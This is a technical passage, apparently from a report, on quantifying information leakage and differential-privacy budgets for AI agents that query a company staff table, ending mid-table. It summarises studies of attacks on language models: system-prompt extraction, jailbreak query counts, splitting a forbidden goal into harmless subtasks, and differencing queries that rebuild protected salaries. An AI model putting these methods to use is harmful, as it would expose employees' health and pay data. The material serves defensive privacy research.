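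The program that publishes the secret when it is a multiple of 8 gives anyone who reads its output at least a one-in-eight chance of naming the secret, compared with 1 in 2⁵⁵ for the other program. Yet it looks slightly safer by mutual information, at 8.17 bits against 9, because losing all 64 bits an eighth of the time adds only 8 bits to the average. The average result of the 2010 census attack hid disclosures in the same way.

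Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. V(S) is the probability that the holder's best single guess at S is right. V(S | Y) is the same probability after the holder has seen the answer, averaged over the possible answers. Min-entropy leakage is:

log₂( V(S | Y) / V(S) )

By this measure, the program that publishes multiples of 8 leaks about 61 bits and the other leaks 9, which puts them in the right order.

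Min-entropy leakage gives an odd result for Keller's flag, however. Before any answers, the holder can guess "no flag" and be right with probability 7/8. With the health table and the lookup, the holder is certain of the flag's value. The disclosure is complete, but the leakage is only log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, because a single guess was already likely to be right.

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Smith and colleagues, 2012) lets the owner specify what counts as success. A gain function g(w, x) gives the holder's gain from guess w when the truth is x. It can reward a guess that is close to the secret or partly right. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the best expected gain after the answers and the best expected gain before them. Suppose the holder gains 1 for naming any employee who has a flag and 0 for naming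 anyone else. The best expected gain is 1/8 without answers and 1 with both permissions, so the g-leakage is 3 bits.

| Measure | Before the answers | After both | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, Keller's flag | 0.54 bits of uncertainty | 0 | 0.54 |
| Min-entropy leakage, Keller's flag | 7/8 chance of a correct guess | 1 | 0.19 |
| g-leakage, naming a flagged employee | 1/8 chance of success | 1 | 3 |

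These figures all describe the same answers to the same agent. To choose between them, the owner has to decide which kind of success for the agent would do harm. Here the harm is naming someone who is ill, so g-leakage is the closest measure.

Issa and colleagues avoid that decision with maximal leakage, which measures the worst case over every secret that depends on the dataset. If it is ℓ bits, the answers multiply the chance of guessing any such secret by at most 2^ℓ, and for some secret the factor comes arbitrarily close to that. The guarantee holds even if the holder picks its target after seeing the answers, as an agent can do by reading through everything it has received and checking whom the answers expose.

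For an exact view, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The limit that the company calculated from answer formats therefore also limits the chance of a correct guess. This doesn't make the limit tighter, since 3 bits are enough to turn a one-in-eight chance into certainty. Maximal leakage also averages over the possible answers, so Issa and colleagues present it as suitable for owners who can accept a very small chance of disclosure. Differential privacy instead applies its limit to every possible answer, including rare ones.

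### How many requests a secret takes

Dividing the bits a holder needs by the bits each answer carries gives a minimum number of requests. Suppose a secret has K equally likely values and the holder wants to identify it with an error probability of at most ε. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to remaining uncertainty, the holder needs at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits about the secret. N answers of at most b bits each carry no more than Nb bits, so:

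N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / b

An agent might be permitted to ask only whether a named employee earns more than a given amount. Each answer is a single bit, so this is about as narrow as a permission can be. If Keller's salary could be any of 65,536 amounts with equal probability, finding it with 90% reliability takes at least 14 requests. The agent can find it exactly in 16 by halving the remaining range each time. With a limit of ten requests a day, it could find her salary on the second day.

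The minimum number of requests grows with the size of the secret. Suppose another permission returns the number of flagged employees in any group the agent describes. Each answer is between 0 and 30, so it carries less than 5 bits. Identifying all 30 flagged employees with 90% reliability therefore takes at least 23 requests. The agent may need more, because the formula doesn't show that any method works in 23. For one person's flag, K is 2 and the formula gives a minimum below zero, so it offers no protection, and one answer can be enough to reveal the flag.

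In this formula, b must include every bit of the answer, not only the bits about the secret. The health table and the lookup each carry 0 bits about Keller's flag on their own, but together they reveal it. Setting b to 0 would wrongly suggest that no number of requests could reveal the flag.

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested the idea that an attacker needs a certain number of queries per bit of information, using attacks on seven language models. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, elicit harmful content, and recover text that the models had been made to forget. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how many bits each reply revealed about whether the attack would succeed, and counted the queries until it did. Attackers who saw only the text of the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's token probabilities needed about a hundred,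 and those who could read its full reasoning needed a few dozen.

For attacks that adjusted each query to the earlier replies, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that did not adapt needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern. Agents can adapt, so the pattern for adaptive attacks is the safer guide for a data owner.

Their main formula puts the minimum number of requests at log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits per query. This cannot be right for exact views, because the minimum keeps growing as the permitted error shrinks, whereas one exact answer to a yes/no question leaves no error. Their version for secrets with K values, which is the source of the numerator above, avoids that problem. But it still multiplies one reply's leakage about the target by the number of replies, which assumes that each reply has its own independent randomness. Several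 views of one staff table don't meet that assumption, which is another reason to count all the bits of each answer.

### Prior knowledge and unlisted secrets

All these calculations, except the partitions and the counts of possible answers, start from probabilities that describe what the holder believed beforehand. If the agent has already read a post in which Keller discusses her condition, the health table and the lookup leak nothing about her flag. Someone who knows only that 30 of 240 employees have a flag learns 0.54 bits from the same answers. The company can choose a plausible starting point, but it cannot see what a particular model learned in training.

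The holder may also start with false beliefs. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, argue that measuring leakage as a reduction in uncertainty is inadequate when an attacker's assumptions may be false. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that Keller has no condition, and then learns that she does. By the usual measure it learned only 0.08 bits, the entropy of its initial belief. But it had given the truth a probability of just 1%, and learning that something so unlikely is true conveys log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extend the min-entropy measure to cover beliefs that may be wrong, such as those based on outdated or misleading information from social networks. Their measure still needs a description of what the attacker believes.

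Logs of past answers don't solve this. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows without limit as the rarest possible input becomes rarer. Here the input is a complete staff table, and any particular table is extremely rare.

The company also has to say which secrets matter, and some of them may not be in the table. A pattern of sick days might suggest a pregnancy, though the table has no column for it. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) studies such effects in programs. In one example, a user has to replace a password with a different one, and an onlooker learns something about the new password. Because the two must differ, the onlooker also learns something about the old one, which the user may still have on another account.

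Bordenabe and colleagues prove that an owner can limit this collateral leakage without knowing what the related secrets are. A cap on total bits has the same advantage, because it also limits what the holder can learn about a pregnancy when the table is their only source of information about it. More precise measures such as g-leakage require someone to name the secret first, so nobody will measure how much the sick-days column reveals about pregnancies unless they think to check.

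## What tests of language-model agents have found

An agent may never work out Keller's salary even when the answers it receives determine it, or may work it out without telling anyone. Researchers can't calculate from the views which will happen, so they test agents directly. Most of these tests count a leak when a protected fact appears in something the agent writes. This measures disclosure, and leaves out facts that someone holding the answers could infer but the agent doesn't write down.

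### Stating conclusions nobody asked for

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, tested whether an agent doing a harmless task will volunteer a sensitive conclusion. Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 synthetic cases, each of which meets three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive, such as a health condition or a plan to change jobs.
2. No single tool's answer supports it.
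3. Some combination of two or more answers does.

In one illustration of the problem, an assistant prepares a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. A contact card identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. Together these suggest that the user is looking for a new job, and the assistant includes that inference in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

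In each case, the agent sees a request and descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, receives stored answers from them, and writes its response. Two to five of the tools are essential, because each returns something the task needs along with one fragment of the sensitive conclusion. Least privilege would not keep the agent from learning the conclusion, since the answers it needs for the task also reveal the conclusion, but the agent can complete the task without stating it.

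With their reasoning modes switched off, the six models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 98.0% of tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. Disclosure rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Disclosure was more common when the conclusion depended on more tools, rising from 78.7% for two tools to 90.9% for three, 91.4% for four and 93.4% for five. Each group contains different cases, so the number of tools may not be the only cause, but there was no sign that spreading the information across more permissions made disclosure less likely.

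Qiao and colleagues also checked whether the high rates came from the format of the test. They reran it on two of the models without the irrelevant tools, and again with the agent collecting one answer at a time. The rate was 85.5% both times, compared with 85.9% for the same two models under the normal procedure. Across all six models, the rate was 82.3% in the one-third of cases that shared the fewest words with the conclusion.

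The score counts a leak only when an agent states the sensitive conclusion, even if the agent already has everything needed to reach it. In one task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B had to check whether two records in a background review matched. One record contained a coded marker and the other explained the code, much like the health table and the staff-code lookup. Both agents chose the same two tools, received identical answers and confirmed the match. Qwen3-32B also said that the marker concerned custody and court outcomes, so only its response counted as a leak.

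The models' written reasoning shows some of what they infer but leave out of their answers. Four models ran the cases again in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The share of final answers that disclosed the conclusion fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning texts. In 440 of the 4,000 runs, it appeared only in the reasoning. It was absent from both texts in 303 runs, so the models wrote it in at least one of them in 92% of runs. A company that logs its agents' reasoning would therefore often store the conclusion, even when the user never saw it.

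Language models also judged whether each case met the three conditions and whether each response disclosed the conclusion. Human reviewers checked 30% of the cases and agreed with the models' judgments 94% of the time on the conditions and 90.3% on the responses. Some of the conclusions are not very sensitive. In one published case, the conclusion is that a person has packet addressing signals in a network trace, which few people would consider private.

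A larger limitation is that every case contains a sensitive conclusion for the agent to find. The 88.6% figure measures how often agents disclose such a conclusion when the clues are present. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how often this happens in real deployments.

### How far instructions and training help

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Qiao and colleagues tested three instructions: to share only what the task required, to share only what suited the recipient and purpose, and to follow privacy law and policy. They also developed a training method called TOP-Align and used it to train Qwen3-32B, first on examples of complete but discreet responses, then on pairs in which one response was better than the other.

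The table shows how often the agents disclosed the conclusion. The "best instruction" is whichever of the three led to the least disclosure in that setting.

| Setting | No safeguard | Best instruction | TOP-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, reasoning off, TOP-Bench | 89.4% | 86.7% | Not tested |
| Same four models, reasoning on, TOP-Bench | 81.4% | 69.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off, 500 separate cases | 78.4% | 74.0% | 64.8% |

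Instructions had more effect when the model reasoned than when it did not, when they had little. Training reduced disclosure by 13.6 percentage points, while task completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%, so the reduction did not come from refusing tasks. The trained model still disclosed the conclusion in almost two-thirds of cases. The 500 test cases were built the same way as the cases used to produce the training data, so the reduction could be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

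TOP-Align changes only the model's output, not its input. The test used only harmless requests, so the results don't show whether a trained model would withhold the conclusion if someone asked for it directly or used prompt injection.

### Rebuilding protected data on purpose

Wang and colleagues studied users who set out to obtain protected data. They tested six systems that answer questions about databases, two of which were commercial (Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent). In one set of tests, the user planned a series of permitted queries and combined the answers. In the other, the user gave the agent one broad objective, and the agent did the planning and combining itself. One of their examples uses differencing to find the tax paid by a region's only taxpayer.

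| System | Success when the user planned the queries | Success when the agent planned them |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source systems | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |

Each system faced 25 tests of each kind, so the 4% for Databricks is a single success. Its 0% is not strong evidence of safety, because a method that works one time in ten would still fail all 25 tests about 7% of the time.

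An attempt counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even if only within one response. The scoring did not require comparing rebuilt records with the real ones, so a success rate of 44% does not mean that users recovered 44% of the protected data. A low rate can also reflect poor performance. DataInterpreter, one of the open-source systems, often failed to connect to the database at all.

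The choice of model made a large difference, but mainly when the agent did the planning. Wang and colleagues ran DB-GPT, another open-source system, with four models in turn:

| Model in DB-GPT | User planned the queries | Agent planned the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

One possible explanation is that a broad objective reveals what the user wants, so a cautious model can refuse it, while a user who asks for one total at a time never has to state a goal. The low rates in the right-hand column could also occur because the agent plans less capably, and the numbers are small. If the first explanation is correct, a model's caution protects least against a patient user who asks only ordinary questions.

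### Spreading the questions across agents and the web

In the tests of single agents, one program received all the answers. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal studied several agents that each hold part of the data. According to Qiao and colleagues, an adversarial agent questions the others in turn, then joins entries from their tables to recover a sensitive attribute. In the invented company, the health table and the staff-code lookup might belong to different agents, and an agent that questioned both could identify who has a health flag.

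*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reports that prompting the defending agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of the reconstructions in Patil and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that each defender knows its own replies but not what the others have revealed. For example, the agent that handles staff codes has no reason to refuse a name if it doesn't know that someone has just asked about health flags.

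Some of the missing information may be outside the organisation. In Li's study, for example, agents identified anonymised interviewees through web searches. Tallam stresses that those agents were authorised to access each source.

Tallam also cites a 2026 experiment on "semantic intent fragmentation", in which a legitimate-looking request breaks down into harmless subtasks that together violate a security policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. That rate covers four mechanisms, including data theft, bulk expansion of access and combining quasi-identifiers, so it doesn't show how often combining quasi-identifiers works on its own.

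### Whether disclosure builds up over time

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested whether agents reveal more during longer tasks, as they might if answers accumulate. The agents, built on Qwen3-32B, worked through 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. They ran each scenario twice, changing only one protected value, for a total of 970 runs of up to 20 turns. Ogundoyin and Ikram recorded when a protected value first appeared in the agents' final answers, messages to each other, visible reasoning or finished documents.

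| Turns | First-time disclosures | Share of the total | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 6.1% | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 60.5% | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 6.1% | 3.8 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 22.2% | 6.9 |

Of the 311 first-time disclosures, 60.5% came between turns 1 and 3. Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that later turns add little and that disclosure does not steadily accumulate. But of the 728 runs with no disclosure by turn 10, 69 (9.5%) still had one in the last ten turns.

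The design also favours early disclosures. Each scenario tracked one designated value, and the totals are consistent with each run contributing at most one disclosure. A run that disclosed its value on turn 2 therefore could not add to the count later, even if it revealed other information. The timing of disclosures may also partly reflect when requests for confirmation came up in the script. Every turn after the first followed one of eight scripted patterns, and requests for confirmation led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for any other pattern.

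Most importantly, this count includes only values that the agents wrote, word for word or in paraphrase. If an agent collected enough payroll totals over 20 turns to calculate Keller's salary but never wrote the salary down, the count would be zero. It would therefore miss the kind of gradual accumulation that matters for the staff table.

Ogundoyin and Ikram separately tested whether someone could infer a protected value from material that did not disclose it. Their 179,098 cases covered single channels (such as the messages alone), pairs of channels, and the combined views of two agents. Their automated judge flagged 550 possible reconstructions, and a manual audit rejected all of them. In most of the two-agent cases, the combined views contained no trace of the true value. In the rest, one agent already had it, so combining the views added nothing.

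This is good evidence that the ordinary traffic in these scenarios did not contain hidden clues to the value, but weaker evidence about agents that have overlapping views of one dataset. The scenarios tested which agents receive a protected value, and they did not have to include other information that would reveal it. An agent can't deduce an account number from unrelated messages. The test also combined at most two channels or two agents, so it could not detect a secret that takes three sources to recover.

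The result is therefore compatible with TOP-Bench, where every case includes clues that lead to the conclusion. Agents usually state such a conclusion when they have the clues, but many workplace conversations may contain none. How often real sets of permissions contain such clues is unknown. When the permissions give exact views of a single table, though, the owner can check for them by calculation, as with the partitions of the two-person company.

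Adding agents had a clearer effect than adding turns. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios with groups of two to ten agents, arranged in different ways. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but more agents learned a protected value in the larger groups. In a hierarchy of seven agents, the value reached an agent outside the original pair in up to 52.2% of scenarios. This rate was zero by definition with only the original two.

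### Failures that come from accumulated context

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work on several tasks in the same mailbox over several days. It contains 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails, notes and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a list of the people allowed to know it. The agent can't see this list and has to judge from context who should know what.

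Agents built on six models handled between 68.1% and 89.5% of individual tasks without a privacy failure, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. A sequence fails if any one of its tasks does. With about six independent tasks per sequence, task success rates of 68.1% and 89.5% would give about 10% and 52% for whole sequences, which is close to the actual results. The lower sequence rates therefore do not show that risk rises as context accumulates. Showing that would require failure rates for each position in the sequence, with tasks of similar difficulty.

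Staab and colleagues found that agents sometimes send the protected fact itself, or more detail than the task needs. In other cases, agents share the information with too many people, for example through a calendar description or a group thread. An agent can also leave out the protected fact but include enough context for the recipient to deduce it.

Failures of this last type happen when the recipient combines the agent's message with other information. Suppose the office agent tells the Legal department that one member will work from home on treatment days. The message does not name Keller, but her colleagues can identify her by seeing who is absent from the office. A filter that searches outgoing messages for her name or diagnosis would find nothing.

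PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues propose, is designed to anticipate this. Before the agent acts, PrivacyFlow plans what information to send and traces where each item came from and why it exists. It then estimates what the recipient already knows and simulates what they could infer. Depending on the risk, it sends a reduced version, blocks the action or asks the user. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a detected privacy failure by 22 to 55 percentage points. A basic privacy instruction changed the pass rate for individual tasks by at most 3.2 points, and sometimes lowered it.

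These gains depend on how well a model can guess what other people know. An observant human might guess correctly what Keller's colleagues know. But if someone keeps last month's payroll totals, the agent would have to know that those totals exist and check whether its next answer would let that person complete a calculation.

### The missing test

A few tests cover more than the agent's final output. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete record of each run, including what the agent retrieved. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming new employees and processing refunds. No agent completed all of them correctly and safely.

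Their scoring penalised agents for reading or carrying forward data that a task did not require. It treated a safety check as not applicable if the agent never reached the risky step, so an agent that failed to write an email got no credit for keeping secrets out of it. The scoring can identify excessive retrieval, but it does not calculate what the retrieved data would reveal in combination.

Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent in all the places it handles data, such as databases, files, memory and messages to other agents, under a single privacy policy. The more important gap for the staff table is that none of these experiments follows one agent as it gains permissions over the same dataset. TOP-Bench gives the agent all six tools at the start of a single task. Even the longer sequences in *PrivacyFlow* add new emails and notes, but not new permissions.

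The staff table could provide such a test. The agent would start with department payroll and gain the other four permissions in the order the teams requested them. After each addition, the testers would calculate which salaries and health flags the accumulated answers determine, then compare these with what the agent discloses during ordinary work. Once the mailroom's November request adds the lookup, the accumulated answers would determine all 240 named health flags, even if the agent had not yet disclosed any.

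## Adding noise and keeping a privacy budget

The company can add random noise to each answer instead of trying to control what the agent does with exact ones. It adds up the most that each noisy answer could reveal about any one person, and stops answering when the total reaches a fixed limit. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, defines how to measure what each answer could reveal so that the total remains valid however the agent combines the answers.

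### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a single person's record that the other lacks and they are otherwise identical. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible answers:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

When δ is zero, adding or removing Keller's record can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Each answer's ε counts against the privacy budget, which caps the total. The ledger records how much the holder has used.

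The other number, δ, allows for rare failures. A procedure that publishes each employee's full row with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, meets the definition with ε at zero. If δ were 1/240, it would expose an average of one of the 240 employees per run. If δ were one in a million, the chance of exposing anyone would be about 1 in 4,000 per run.

The definition protects one record, so the owner has to check that a record covers everything about a person. The staff table has one row for each employee. If the company kept a row for each monthly payslip instead, removing a person would take out twelve rows for each year. Each removal can multiply the probability of an answer by up to e^ε, so an ε of 1 for each row would be an ε of 12 for a person's payslips over a year.

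### Noise on a payroll total

Removing one person changes a count by at most 1. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes how a database can meet the definition with δ at zero by adding noise to the count from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and the average size of the error equals its scale.

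A payroll total needs more noise, because one record can change it by a whole salary. The company first sets a cap of, say, 100,000 and counts any higher salary as 100,000. It has to choose the cap without looking at the table, since a cap equal to the highest salary would reveal that salary. The noise then has a scale of 100,000/ε.

Legal's payroll is 411,000 with Keller and 327,000 without her. At an ε of 1, a noisy answer of 380,000 is about 1.25 times as likely if her record is in the table as if it isn't. The highest ratio is e^0.84, or about 2.3, which applies to any answer above 411,000. For an employee at the cap, the highest ratio would be e, the most that the definition allows for this ε.

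| ε for one answer | Average error | As a share of Legal's payroll | As a share of the company's payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 24% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 243% | 7.6% |

The noise also protects against outside knowledge. If an agent finds the other five Legal salaries on the web and subtracts them from a noisy total at an ε of 1, it gets Keller's 84,000 plus an error that averages 100,000 in size. Under a general property of differential privacy called post-processing, no calculation on a noisy answer can increase its ε unless it uses the original data again.

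### What ε means for beliefs

Suppose a holder knows every record except Keller's and thinks there is a 50% chance that hers is in the table. If δ is zero, an answer can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so the holder's confidence that her record is there can rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Total ε | Highest possible confidence from even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |
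| 20 | 99.9999998% |

The same limits apply to her health flag if the answers are noisy counts of flagged staff, because an unflagged record adds nothing to such a count. A holder who knows that 30 of the 240 employees have a flag starts with a 12.5% probability that she has one, and an ε of 1 can raise that to 28% at most. An ε of 20 would still allow near certainty. These are upper limits, and an actual holder may learn much less.

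### How the charges add up

Basic composition is the rule that the ε values of separate answers add up, as do their δ values. A hundred answers with an ε of 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 10.

Under differential privacy, the health table and the staff-code lookup each have a nonzero privacy loss, even though neither reveals Keller's flag on its own. Both give exact answers, so removing one record can make a possible answer impossible, and no finite ε covers that. The privacy-loss bound for a noisy answer applies whatever else the holder knows, including the answers from every other permission. Adding these bounds therefore accounts for what the answers reveal together, whereas adding up the bits each answer reveals about one secret can miss it.

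Basic composition is often too pessimistic, because it assumes that every answer does the maximum damage in the same direction. The privacy loss of one answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two neighbouring datasets. This loss varies with the noise. Some answers point towards Keller's record being in the table and others point away from it, so over many answers the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition uses this. For k answers with the same ε and no δ of their own, Rogers and colleagues give the total as:

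kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

The first term bounds the average loss and grows in proportion to k. The second allows for losses above that average and grows only with the square root of k. For 100 answers at 0.1 each and a δ of one in a million, the terms are 1.05 and 5.26, which total about 6.3.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition, δ of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
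| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

With these settings, the advanced formula gives the lower total only from the 35th answer on. An owner can apply whichever bound is smaller.

### One budget for each dataset and holder

Suppose twenty teams each obtain a permission to request the number of flagged employees in Legal, and the company gives every permission its own budget of 1. The agent makes one request under each and receives twenty counts with separate noise. It already knows the other five members' flags and considers Keller equally likely to be flagged or not. It can guess her flag correctly about 70% of the time from one count and about 94% of the time from the average of all twenty.

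Every permission stayed within its budget, but the holder's only remaining guarantee is an ε of 20. Advanced composition doesn't help when the individual ε values are this large. Giving each permission its own budget repeats the mistake of reviewing each permission separately, because the guarantee weakens with every approval and nobody decides how weak it should become.

The company therefore has to keep one ledger for each combination of dataset and holder. It can still give each permission an allowance, as long as the allowances total no more than the overall budget. For example, ten permissions could get 0.1 each from a budget of 1, but an allowance for an eleventh would have to come out of the other ten.

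"Dataset" here has to include every extract and every later version of the same records. The fair-pay table contains the same salaries as the staff table, so requests to either count against the same budget. Most salaries also stay the same from one day to the next, so if the budget reset each morning, the agent could ask the same question daily and average out the noise.

The agent's copies and sub-agents belong to the same holder, so they all need to share one privacy budget. If two agents have separate budgets of 1 and the same manager reads both outputs, the privacy loss to that manager can reach 2. A company that can't tell which agents exchange information could keep one budget for all of them, which is the safest choice but uses up the budget soonest.

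### Agents that decide as they go

An agent chooses each request after seeing earlier answers, and often decides along the way how many requests to make and how accurate each answer should be. Under the composition theorems before 2016, an analyst could choose each question after seeing the previous answers, but had to fix the number of questions and the ε of each in advance. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold, and so can't know beforehand how many questions that will take.

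Two tools track privacy loss across a series of requests. A privacy filter takes the privacy-loss bounds for the past requests and the next one, and returns "continue" or "halt" before the database answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, it halts before the total privacy loss exceeds a cap. A privacy odometer needs no cap. It reports a running total that, with the same probability, is never lower than the true loss.

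Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition works for both, so a company can add up the ε values and refuse any request that would push the total over the budget. This filter uses only the ε values, not the contents of the table, so a refusal reveals nothing further about anyone's record.

Inserting the ε values that the agent chose into the advanced formula can give a total that is too low, since the agent may have based those choices on the noise in earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues built a valid filter whose total grows at the same rate as advanced composition, but with larger constants. They also proved that in certain cases an odometer's total must be larger than the advanced formula would give, because an odometer has to be correct at every point where the agent might stop, while a filter has to enforce only one cap.

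*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) showed that filters with a cap set in advance do not need the larger constants. A cap of 6.3 with a δ of one in a million would therefore still permit a hundred answers at 0.1 each, even if the agent chose those amounts one request at a time.

### What adaptivity costs under exact accounting

Newer accounting methods are more precise because they track the whole distribution of each answer's privacy loss instead of one number. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a filter can use these methods when an agent decides as it goes how much of the privacy budget each query uses. The paper calls a filter free if the budget it enforces is also the privacy guarantee for the whole interaction, with no extra privacy loss from the agent's choices. A filter that adds up ε values is free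 in this sense.

The obvious filter for exact accounting combines the loss distributions of all the answers so far and compares the result with the budget. Regehr and colleagues call this the natural filter and prove that it does not always enforce the budget when the agent chooses requests based on earlier answers. Suppose the agent can follow its first request with either of two others, one with a small chance of a large loss and the other with a large chance of a small loss. Each sequence may fit the budget by itself. But an agent that picks its second request according to the first answer can cause more privacy loss than either fixed sequence, and the filter checks only the fixed sequences.

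Apart from some degenerate cases, the natural filter is free for every budget only if, for any two combinations of permitted requests, one is at least as private as the other in every respect. Few realistic sets of requests meet this condition. Answers with Gaussian noise do, because one number, μ, describes their privacy loss exactly, and the μ for several answers together is the square root of the sum of their squared μs. A hundred payroll totals with a μ of 0.1 each, or noise with a standard deviation of 1,000,000, have a combined μ of 1. A holder who started at even odds on whether Keller's record is in the table could then guess correctly 69% of the time on average, though a few unlucky answers would make the holder much more confident.

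When the natural filter fails, the true ε and δ can exceed the intended ones. For requests whose losses are symmetric between the two neighbouring datasets, Regehr and colleagues prove that the factor by which they do so grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It is not known whether the excess actually gets that large. The bound multiplies ε + 1 rather than ε, so it is of little use for small budgets.

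They also describe filters that avoid the problem. After each answer, a residue filter replaces the remaining budget with a smaller one, chosen so that the new budget and the privacy loss from that answer together fit within the old one. When each request uses a tiny part of a large budget, their Gaussian version allows about 57% more requests on average than the earlier Gaussian filter, and as many as if the agent had fixed the privacy loss of every request beforehand. For a company with a small budget and a few dozen requests, simply adding up the privacy losses is easier to check and allows nearly as many requests.

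### Charging each person separately

Duarte works in Sales, so a request for Legal's payroll doesn't use her record. Each employee's record affects only one department total, so requesting all nine totals at an ε of 1 each uses 1 of the privacy budget instead of 9. Requesting the five age-band totals uses another 1.

Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic extended this idea in 2021 with filters that keep a balance for each person. Keller's salary is 84% of the cap, so a company-wide total at an ε of 1 lowers her balance by at most 0.84, while Duarte, who earns 46,000, loses 0.46. The database leaves a person out of later answers once their balance is too low. With individual budgets of 10, Keller would drop out after 11 such totals and Duarte after 21. Better-paid employees drop out first, so the totals become too low as well as noisy. The company also has to keep the balances secret, because they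 depend on the salaries.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied individual budgets to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. Every document starts with a budget, and a question uses up budget only from documents that pass a relevance threshold. In the main tests, each document could contribute to only one question. A hundred questions at an ε of 10 each therefore had a total ε of 10, whereas counting every question against every document would have given a total of 1,000.

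At a total ε of 10, the method usually gave better answers than the same model without any documents. That is a modest standard, but the ordinary method, which counts privacy loss against all documents, needed a total ε above 1,000 to meet it. Wu and colleagues also tried to detect whether particular medical conversations were in a collection of about 200,000, using 30 tailored questions for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored about 0.6 against an unprotected system and about 0.5 against the protected ones. The test was not demanding, because the attack was weak even without protection. The formal guarantee is also weak. At an ε of 10, an attacker who starts with even odds could become as much as 99.995% confident that a conversation is in the collection.

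Individual budgets save the most when different questions need different records. With a fixed relevance threshold, 78.8% of the documents the system retrieved for one set of unrelated questions were among the 50 most relevant, compared with 17.6% for linked questions that needed many of the same documents. Setting a separate threshold for each question raised the figure for linked questions to 40.7%. The staff table is closer to the linked questions, because company-wide totals all use the same 240 records.

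### Drawing the noise once

The office agent may request the same total many times. If the database adds new noise each time, every repeat uses more of the privacy budget and helps the agent average the noise away. The database can instead store the first noisy answer and return it again. These repeats use no more of the budget because they are post-processing of an answer already released.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents RootGuard, a system built on this principle to protect users whose agents send medical measurements to outside services. RootGuard adds noise to each measurement once and calculates everything else, such as body mass index from height and weight, from the noisy values. If new noise were added each time instead, sending one measurement to two services would use twice as much of the privacy budget.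 A derived value with its own separate noise can reveal even more than its nominal ε suggests, because some formulas magnify small differences in the original measurement.

The experiments tested eight diagnostic formulas on measurements from an American health survey. In the main comparison, a service asked about each measurement an average of two times before requesting the values it needed for a diagnosis.

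| | New noise each time | Noise drawn once |
|---|---|---|
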